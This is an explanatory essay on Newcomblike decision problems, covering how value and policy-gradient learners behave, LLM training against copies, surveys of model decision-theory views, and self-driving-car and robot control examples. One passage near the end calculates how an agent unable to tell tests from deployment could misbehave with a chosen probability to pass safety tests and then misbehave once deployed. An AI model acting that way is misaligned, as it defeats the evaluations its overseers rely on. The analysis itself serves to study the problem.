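A Newcomblike decision process is a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theorists assume that other players respond in their own interest. Bell and colleagues had in mind cases such as drivers exploiting a self-driving car's cautious habits.

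Their version of Newcomb's problem has small prizes. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the other box 5, so the two actions have these values:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Two-boxing is worth 5 more at every p. But the policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always one-box. This policy never takes the action with the higher value, so it doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation.

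### What a value learner can settle on

A value learner stores an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the state it reached. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by trying another.

If such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates approach the true values of actions for an agent that follows that policy. If an action it had stopped taking were better than those it still takes, it would discover this through its occasional experiments and switch instead of settling. So any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. In the small version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box, so a learner that settles earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

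The proof requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, but less and less frequently. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomizes meets this condition, so an agent that settled on one-boxing before finding out what two-boxing pays could keep one-boxing and earn twice as much as it would if it had found out.

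Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the environment's response only slightly. Death in Damascus shows why continuity matters. The agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has predicted its policy and will wait in one of them. Surviving is worth 10. If Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. If Death instead always goes to the city the agent is more likely to visit, and to Damascus in a tie, no policy is ratifiable. Wherever Death is going, the agent does better in the other city, but if the agent's policy were to always go to that other city, Death would go there too.

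A process can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. In the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20, always choosing $10 is ratifiable, so a learner can get stuck on that policy, as the action version of FDT can.

### When the learner never settles

Even if a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. A common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it chooses at random. It can't settle in Death in Damascus because it never mixes the two cities evenly. A softmax learner can, because its probability of taking an action rises smoothly with that action's estimated reward. It favours the action with the highest estimate more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. But Bell and colleagues constructed the three-action Repellor Problem, in which softmax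 fails too. The only ratifiable policy is to mix all three actions evenly, but near that mixture, taking an action more often raises its reward, so the learner drifts away.

Their experiments used tiny problems. One was a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is therefore to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran a softmax learner for 5,000 steps, lowering its temperature at a range of speeds, with at least 20,000 runs for each speed. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

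Another experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probabilities as the agent. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat it. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three moves evenly, which averages −3. In five runs with each type of learner, neither settled. The ε-greedy learner kept switching its favourite move, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjectured but didn't prove that neither type can ever settle in this game. Not settling may even help the agent here, because it draws most rounds while it stays with one move.

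### The transparent boxes as a learning problem

The transparent Newcomb problem fits this framework if the agent begins in a waiting room. From there it moves to a room where box B is full or to one where it is empty, and then it chooses. Let p now be the probability that its policy one-boxes at a full box. Suppose that the predictor samples one choice from the policy and misreads it 1% of the time. The probability of a full box is then

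d(p) = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

In either room, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the learner's policy is, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box in both. If it already two-boxes at an empty box, its results change as follows while it learns to two-box at a full one:

| Chance of one-boxing at a full box | How often box B is full | Average payoff at a full box | Average payoff overall |
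|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| 50% | 50% | $1,000,500 | $500,750 |
| 10% | 10.8% | $1,000,900 | $108,989 |
| 0% | 1% | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

By the end, the agent earns $1,000 more when the box is full, but its average payoff has fallen by $979,010. Its estimates for the two rooms with boxes are correct throughout. Its estimate for the waiting room falls steadily, but this never changes what the agent does because it has no choice there.

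When the box is opaque, the policy an agent learns depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that if she foresees each choice with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomizes, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. One-boxing then usually brings a high reward and two-boxing usually doesn't, so the agent learns to one-box. If she knows only the probabilities, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent happens to try, so two-boxing looks better. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, this is why ordinary reinforcement learning encourages CDT, because once the policy is fixed, the agent picks its actions at random, and they normally correlate only with what they cause.

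A value learner is therefore closer to an EDT agent than to a CDT agent. It chooses by how much reward each action has brought in its current state, which matches CDT's advice when nobody can foresee its random choices. If box B is transparent and full, the learner takes both boxes whether or not anyone can foresee those choices, as EDT and CDT both recommend.

### The term the learner drops

Other learners adjust their policy directly instead of storing values. They estimate how their average return would change if they altered the policy slightly, then move in the direction that raises it. Leaving out the waiting room, the average return is the probability of starting in each state multiplied by the value of that state:

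J(π) = Σₛ d(s; π) · V(s; π)

By the product rule, its gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σₛ d(s; π) · ∇V(s; π) + Σₛ V(s; π) · ∇d(s; π)

The first term measures how a change in policy affects the agent's results from the states it finds itself in. The second measures how the change affects which states it finds itself in. For an agent that two-boxes at an empty box, the slope with respect to p is

dJ/dp = −$1,000 × d(p) + 0.98 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000p)

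When p is one half, the first term is −$500 and the second is +$979,510. The second term is the reward for being predictably willing to leave the $1,000.

Standard policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual from the same state. They treat the start states as given, so they estimate only the first term. This term is negative for every p, so the agent learns to two-box, although the term they omit is always more than 900 times as large.

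In a comment on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a study of a language model trained against copies of itself, a reader works through the opaque version. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and every attempt pays 10p, minus 1 if the agent one-boxes. The average payoff is then 9p, so raising p would increase it. But the trainer compares attempts by the same model, which all receive the same 10p. They differ only in the 1 that one-boxers lose, so training reduces p.

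An agent can estimate the missing term by comparing periods in which it followed different policies. If it one-boxed 40% of the time when the box was full, and after a long period switched to 60%, its average payoff would rise from about $402,800 to $598,600. Bell and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the learner predicts its return from the whole policy, but they were unsure how practical it would be.

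The missing term matters because the predictor responds directly to the current policy. If she relied instead on the agent's record from earlier rounds, one-boxing now would cause her to fill the box more often later. A value learner that could see its own record and looked far enough ahead could then learn to one-box for ordinary causal reasons.

### Learners that score whole policies

Some training methods keep both terms because they judge a policy by its total return. Readers of the Kimi study suggested evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered copies of a model, test each one, and shift the model towards the copies that scored best. If the predictor examines the same copy that faces the boxes, the copy's score reflects how often box B was full. One reader predicted, without running an experiment, that this method would teach a model to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker,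 where EDT refuses.

Topper's evolutionary simulation of the transparent problem also selected policies by their total earnings, but its agents did not learn, and each followed either FDT or CDT for life. In the three random runs that FDT dominated, the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time.

Topper also simulated a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents, split equally between FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, who acted as CDT agents would. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal pointed to another FDT agent. They averaged 6.8 points a round in the first generation, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and eventually took over the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT.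 These simulations show which of the supplied rules selection favours, but not whether a learner could discover FDT for itself.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies explicitly. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent consider a set of hypotheses without giving each a probability. It judges a policy by its expected result under the worst of them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy R knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing, and predicts one-boxing with probability

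m = (2R − 1)p + (1 − R)

The agent's average payoff is 10m + (1 − p). It changes with p at a rate of 10(2R − 1) − 1, which is positive when the accuracy R is above 0.55. The agent should therefore always one-box above that accuracy and always two-box below it. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives the same average payoff. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, including in Death in Damascus, where the best policy is to randomize.

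This tests planning rather than learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent's worst-case reasoning made no difference, since an agent that knows the environment exactly has only one hypothesis to consider. Any agent that scored policies with the same formula would have done as well. The part of infra-Bayesianism most relevant to transparent boxes is its update rule, which keeps a record of what the agent's policy would have earned in possibilities that an observation rules out. An agent looking at a full box would need this record to see why it should leave the $1,000, but the test used the opaque problem, in which the agent observes nothing before choosing.

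The two kinds of learner compare as follows, assuming an accurate predictor and enough exploration:

| Problem | Scores actions | Scores whole policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predictor knows the probabilities | Two-box | One-box |
| Opaque box, predictor foresees each choice | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent boxes, box B full | Two-box | One-box |

### Training a language model against its copies

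The Kimi study shows the same effect in a large language model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which cooperating lost it one point and gave the other player two. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts in every round of training. The trainers graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

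Suppose that 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training reinforces defection and discourages cooperation. A group that always cooperated would average 1 point and one that always defected would average 0, but the calculation doesn't include this comparison. The average score had fallen by the time the trainers stopped, after 70 rounds.

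The model's stated opinions also changed, which was less predictable. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. It called cooperation with a twin irrational in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The trainers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, so its size in ordinary training is unknown. They also point out that developers can reinforce mutual cooperation by rewarding a team of copies for its total score.

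One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that even FDT would probably recommend defecting in this set-up. Training rewards an attempt only for beating the group's average, and the copies can't all do that, so a model that aimed to have its behaviour reinforced would be competing with its copies. FDT would recommend cooperating if the model instead aimed to score the points described in the prompt.

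### What language models say and what they choose

Language models without such training usually say they would one-box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in June 2025 that every model tested chose one box, though none mentioned FDT. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found in early 2026 that newer models would also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends this combination, but so does EDT if the agent notices its own craving. In the Kimi study, two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each said in all 100 answers that they preferred FDT.

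The main test of such views is DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test understanding and have correct answers, while 130 ask for the model's own view. More capable models tend to agree more with EDT on those 130. But EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer on this test, as members of the team behind the questions explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7. They identified 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't consistently side with EDT. Choosing a policy before the observation leads to a different answer from EDT's on only two of them.

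The trend is therefore very weak evidence of what models would do if they could see that the box was full. DTBench has a few questions of that kind, including Parfit's hitchhiker, and its developers tentatively plan to add more to measure this tendency separately.

All of these results are stated opinions. The 2025 survey warned that what a model says might not predict what it would do, since anyone facing a fallible predictor has a reason to claim to be a one-boxer. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead had nine models choose moves in a prisoner's dilemma, after telling them how similar they were to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made every choice ten times.

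Six of the nine models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, seven times out of ten, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level. In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed to maximize their own payoff, and they cited the link between the two players' choices more often as similarity rose.

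Many of the models treated the similarity score s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used to train Kimi, cooperating is then worth 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so the agent should cooperate when s is above 50%. A few models assumed that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. Defecting would then be worth 2 − 2s, and the threshold would rise to 75%.

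FDT recommends cooperation only if the other player's choice depends on the same decision procedure. Kundu and colleagues tested whether the source of the score affected the models' choices by telling them in some trials that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified the score as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The cooperation in these trials can't have come from sound functional reasoning, because matching coin tosses are no evidence that two players decide in the same way.

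## Does policy-level reasoning help in physical control tasks?

Policy-level reasoning can help in a physical control task when people respond to the controller's policy, when several machines run the same controller, or when a controller can't distinguish between situations it faces. It changes nothing in ordinary regulation, such as keeping a room at a set temperature. Even where it helps, engineers can usually get the benefit through causal reasoning, by choosing good software before they release the machine. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

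### Regulation with no predictor

Let x be a machine's distance from its target and u the correction the controller applies, so the next distance is x′ = x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with both the distance and the size of the correction. The controller is designed to minimize the total penalty over an unlimited number of steps.

Dynamic programming finds the best correction one step at a time. If the lowest total cost from error x is Px² for some number P, the Bellman equation is

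Px² = minᵤ [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ]

The best correction is u = −Px / (1 + P). Substituting this gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and u is about −0.618x.

A direct search compares whole policies of the form u = −kx, where the gain k is the fraction of the error that the controller removes at each step. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − k each time, so the total cost is

x² × (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

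The cost is lowest when k² + k = 1, which again gives k = 0.618 and a cost of 1.618x². Removing the whole error at once gives a cost of 2x². FDT, CDT and EDT all recommend the same correction, because the problem is a Markov decision process and nothing in it responds to the policy.

Forecasts of the weather or of electricity demand don't change this. Suppose wind adds a random push w at each step, with mean zero and variance σ². Without a forecast, the best gain is still 0.618, and the wind adds 1.618σ² to the average cost per step. If the controller learns w before it acts, it should apply u = −0.618(x + w), and the wind then adds only 0.618σ². The forecast is useful, but the wind doesn't depend on the controller's policy, so the forecast is just another observation, unlike a prediction of the agent itself in Newcomb's problem.

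Longer forecasts make the calculation harder but don't change its logic. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that receives a forecast of the next several steps, then another when those steps are over. Treating each possible forecast as part of the state would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the forecast. The paper proves that the best achievable value, averaged over the forecasts that might arrive, still satisfies a Bellman equation on the original states. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a wind-energy storage problem.

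### When the surroundings respond to the controller

The regulator's two calculations give different answers if the disturbances depend on the controller's policy. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, call this performative control, and one of their examples is a self-driving car that changes how nearby drivers and pedestrians behave. *Distribution-Free Guarantees for Systems with Decision-Dependent Noise* (2024) distinguishes two goals for such a system. A performatively stable controller is the best one for the noise it induces, which makes it the engineering counterpart of a ratifiable policy. A performatively optimal controller gives the best results when each candidate is judged under the noise it would induce, but it may not be the best response to its own noise.

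To see the difference, suppose that people near a robot move more erratically if they know it corrects sharply, so that the variance of the disturbance is 1 + k. The average cost per step is then

(1 + k) × (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

A controller that takes the noise as given still chooses a gain of 0.618, because that gain is best for any fixed amount of noise. Its average cost is 2.618. The best policy uses a lower gain of about 0.474 and has an average cost of 2.496, about 5% less. At every step, a controller following this policy could lower its cost slightly by correcting harder just once, because people respond to its known gain and not to the current correction.

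Cai and colleagues give conditions under which a unique stable controller exists. If the system is strongly stable, a small total influence of the policy on the system is sufficient. They also give a learning method that approaches the stable controller, so it would settle on the counterpart of 0.618, not 0.474. An engineer who knew how people responded could choose 0.474 by ordinary causal reasoning, because installing the gentler controller causes people to be calmer.

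### A car that others expect to yield

Self-driving cars are the main real example of machines whose policies other people predict. Bell and colleagues imagine testing one by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving would probably do better, since the accidents it avoided would outweigh the longer journeys. But once careful cars were common, drivers would learn that the cars rarely take risks, and might cut in front of them or refuse to give way. The experiment can't detect this disadvantage because it varies the car's driving while keeping everyone's expectations the same, so it measures only the first term of the two-term gradient.

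Some drivers do take advantage of cautious cars. In *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a woman told InsideEVs that she goes first at stop signs even without the right of way, because she knows that a Waymo robotaxi will stop. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same behavior in Waymo's recordings of traffic. They compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human, and a similar difference remained when they matched the cases by speed.

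These drivers may be exploiting the car's caution, or they may have correctly judged that it is safer to cut in front of a car that brakes smoothly. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. Gaps of less than five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cases against 14.4%), which doesn't suggest that drivers were recklessly taking advantage of it.

Now suppose that a pedestrian decides whether to step out by predicting whether the car will brake. If the car's policy is to brake, she always steps out, and the delay costs D. If its policy is to keep going, she steps out only when she has misjudged it, which happens with probability e, and the collision costs C. Keeping going is the better policy only if

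e × C < D, or e < D / C

With a delay worth $1 and a collision worth $10 million, the break-even error rate is one in ten million. If one pedestrian in a million stepped out by mistake, a policy of keeping going would cost $10 per encounter, ten times as much as braking. Pedestrians include small children and people looking at their phones, so no realistic prediction would be nearly accurate enough. Policy-level reasoning therefore recommends braking, as CDT and EDT do. The case for braking is even stronger if only some people would step out in front of a car they expected to stop, because braking then costs less on average.

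The structure is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail, where refusing risked a large loss to avoid a small one. The verdict can change if the worst outcome is mild:

| If neither side gives way | Cost | Break-even error, for a $1 delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal collision | $10,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Dented bumper | $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Awkward standoff | $5 | 1 in 5 |

A car that edges forward at a stop sign risks only a standoff, as long as it would still brake for anyone in its path. Other drivers could easily predict this policy well enough to make it worthwhile. Waymo has moved in this direction, confirming that it reprogrammed its cars to drive more assertively because passive driving can disrupt traffic, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Caution can also cause accidents. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing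 into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that nearly all of Waymo's own mistakes came from excessive caution, such as stopping in a freeway lane. But other drivers caused most of the crashes, and Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

A car could also brake almost every time but leave a very small random chance that it won't. If a pedestrian would gain $1 by stepping out and lose $10 million in a collision, a chance of slightly more than one in ten million should deter her. The car would still brake for practically everyone who stepped out by mistake. This works in theory, but only if pedestrians know about the chance and weigh such tiny probabilities correctly. Bell and colleagues doubt that people reason rationally about unlikely disasters like car crashes, and expect them to rely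 instead on a simplified picture of how the car drives.

A self-driving car that meets the same people repeatedly can discourage bullying without anyone predicting its policy. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which they met a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. They earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In one group, the car always backed off if the player drove onto the bridge out of turn, and players who discovered this tended to bully it at every opportunity. In the other group, a car that had been bullied crossed very slowly in the next round, which cut the player's earnings to 2 cents. Most of those players stopped bullying it after a few rounds. A CDT agent that looked far enough ahead would have good reason to punish bullies,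 because punishing a player now causes better treatment later.

### Identical controllers at a junction

Cars that run the same software can face a coordination problem even if nobody predicts them. Suppose two such cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each must go or wait. If both wait, or both go and then stop in time, they lose two seconds and try again. A deterministic controller that receives the same input in both cars will make the same choice in both, so they never get through.

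In *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023) expect a car company to put the same control algorithm in all its cars. In their simplest example, two machines receive a penalty of 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they choose different ones. Any deterministic rule they share gives a penalty of 1, while having each machine toss a coin lowers the average to 0.5. At the junction, coin tosses would get one car through after two attempts on average, provided the tosses are independent. If the two cars started their random number generators from the same seed, they would get the same results and stay stuck.

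A shared tie-breaking rule works better than flipping coins because no attempt is wasted. Under the rule "give way to the car on your right", the car that sees the other on its right waits, and the other goes. As in the numbered volunteer's dilemma, the machines share a policy but receive different inputs. Small physical differences can also break the tie. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations in which two cars in identical positions both yielded, leaving the passing order unresolved. When one car started at a different speed, an order emerged.

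An FDT agent finds these solutions by considering what would happen if every copy followed a given policy. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) describes players who reason in a similar way, so in a game of chicken they either both swerve or both drive straight. Control engineers can get the same result without a new decision theory. Sudhakara and Nayyar imagine a coordinator who knows only what both machines know and chooses a single rule for them to apply to their private readings. They prove that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to finding the best shared policy, and solve it by dynamic programming.

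If the machines also share a goal, the best shared policy is one that CDT agents would keep to. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that when all the agents receive the same payoff and no small change to their shared policy would raise it, no single agent can do better by departing from that policy. They illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. Serving both groups is worth 2 and serving only one is worth 1. If the taxis must share a policy and nothing distinguishes them, each should toss a coin to choose a group, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other is equally likely to choose either group.

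However, CDT agents may also stick to a bad policy. In another version, both groups are large and need both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins now averages only 0.5, but a taxi that expects the other to toss a coin still has no reason to stop tossing its own. An agent that compares whole policies would see that always going home is worth 1, as would the engineer who wrote the software.

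The theorem doesn't apply to cars that put their own passengers first. If each car gained by pushing in but all would be worse off if every car did, they would be in the twins' prisoner's dilemma, where FDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. The difference between the two theories therefore matters more for machines with conflicting goals than for a fleet with a shared goal.

### The transparent boxes as a reaching task

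In the philosophers' version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent chooses once. A robot arm would need many small movements to reach box B, and could turn aside at any of them to pick up box A as well. Suppose the reach takes 100 steps, and at each there is a small chance that the arm switches to taking both boxes, either because of motor noise or because the controller has changed its plan. The predictor simulates one reach towards a full box, with random noise of its own, and misreads the result 1% of the time. If the arm takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the results are:

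| Chance of switching at each step | Arm finishes with box B only | Box B is full | Forecast matches the act | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99% | 99% | $990,010 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 82% | $897,000 |
| 0.69% | 50% | 50% | 50% | $501,000 |
| 10% | Almost never | 1% | 99% | $11,000 |

Noise soon ruins the predictor's accuracy, because her simulation can't reproduce the real arm's random slips. In the third row, her forecasts about an arm that aims for box B alone are no better than a coin toss. FDT still recommends aiming for box B alone, because box B is full 50 times as often for that arm as for one that aims for both boxes, which would earn only $11,000. The earlier threshold of 50.03% doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the predictor was equally accurate about every policy, and she is still very reliable about an arm that aims for both.

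The predictor could overcome the noise by running many simulations and filling box B if most of them ended with the arm taking only box B. But an arm that knew this could deliberately take both boxes 49% of the time and box B would still be full, which would earn the arm about $485 more on average. Neal similarly finds that in the opaque problem, an agent may do best by choosing at random when the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

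A controller that replans after every step can correct motor errors, but it also chooses again which boxes to take. A CDT or EDT controller that sees the million will turn towards both boxes the first time it replans, even if it began by aiming for one. An FDT controller also recalculates, but it accounts for the effect of each response on the simulation, so it keeps heading for one box. An engineer could get the same behavior from a simpler machine by letting it replan its path but not its goal.

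Camera errors can change FDT's recommendation. Suppose the camera misreads a full box as empty, or an empty one as full, 1% of the time, and the predictor forecasts what the arm would do in front of a box that is really full. The arm will sometimes see a full box as empty, so its response to an apparently empty box influences the predictor's forecast. If the arm takes both boxes whenever box B looks empty, it averages about $980,200. If it always takes box B alone, it averages $990,000. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 even when box B looks empty. The recommendation changes once the camera's error rate exceeds about one in 100,000.

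The same camera makes EDT take one box when box B looks full. The agent can no longer be sure from the picture what is in the box, so its choice is again evidence about the contents. If it takes one box, the million is almost certainly there. If it takes both, the chance is only even, because a full box is as rare for a two-boxing agent as a camera error. EDT also changes its verdict at an error rate of about one in 100,000. CDT still takes both boxes. EDT and FDT therefore disagree about a full box only if the agent can be virtually certain of what it sees, which few physical machines can be.

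If the predictor asks only how the software responds to the input "full", camera errors don't affect her forecast, and FDT again recommends taking both boxes when box B looks empty.

### Controllers that confuse two situations

A physical agent generally can't observe the complete state of the world. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that such agents compensate by remembering what they have seen, where they have been and what they have tried. A controller without memory may have to respond the same way to two situations that need different actions.

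Suppose a robot is just to the left or just to the right of its charger, with equal probability, and its sensor gives the same reading on either side. A move in the wrong direction bumps it into a wall and leaves it where it was. If it has no memory and always moves right, half the time it never reaches the charger. If it moves right with probability p at each step, the average number of steps is

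½ × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

The average number of steps is lowest at p = ½, where it is two. A robot that could remember bumping into the wall would need only 1.5 steps on average.

Nobody predicts this robot's actions, but the method that solved the regulator problem still fails if one treats the sensor reading as the state and assigns it a single best action. The value of moving left depends on which side the robot is likely to be on, and that depends on what its policy would already have done. Searching over whole policies avoids this problem. The result is consistent with CDT, because a robot that always moved right and was still searching would conclude that it was on the right and should move left. The best policy is ratifiable, as it is for the absent-minded driver.

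A controller may also be unable to distinguish a test from real use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers an agent that developers first put through simulations, such as an autonomous vehicle tested in the city, on the highway and in bad weather. They deploy it only if it behaves as intended. Suppose that failing a test is worth 0 to the agent, behaving well once deployed is worth 1, and misbehaving is worth 3. If it misbehaves with probability b whenever it is in this situation, and there is one test, it can expect

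(1 − b) × (1 + 2b)

which is highest at b = ¼. If it must pass two such tests in a row, the first factor becomes (1 − b)² and the best policy is never to misbehave. In general, if misbehaving is worth M times as much as behaving well, M − 1 tests are enough. Such tests are the closest thing that engineers have to Newcomb's predictor, since they run the same software and act on the result. But they work only if the agent can't tell that it is in a simulation.

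### Experiments on physical systems

Literature searches have found no experiment in which an FDT agent controlled a physical machine. Topper and Aryal and colleagues tested their agents only in simulated games. An unpublished or industrial test may exist, but a general FDT controller would be hard to build because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, there is still no way to measure logical dependence.

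The nearest physical experiment used game theory instead. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. Every half second, if a collision seemed possible, the controller chose randomly between full speed and half speed, using probabilities computed in advance from a game-theoretic model. Until one side gave way, there was always some chance that the vehicle would not yield. When the two were in conflict, the pedestrian eventually won 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%.

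Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, and the model fitted this pattern well. But the best fit implied that they would give up only three seconds of their time to avoid a collision. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians knew that an operator on board could stop it. In three cases, people pushed ahead to test the operator. Soni and Fox suggest that most pedestrians may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss as well as an actual collision. If so, a vehicle might be able to deter people without endangering them.

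The experiment doesn't show how much time the threat saved, because no group of pedestrians faced a vehicle that always yielded. Even if such a comparison favored the less yielding vehicle, it wouldn't be evidence for FDT over CDT. The engineers choose the software before the pedestrians form their expectations, so a causal decision theorist could recommend the same design. To separate the theories, the machine would have to make its own choice after someone had predicted it.
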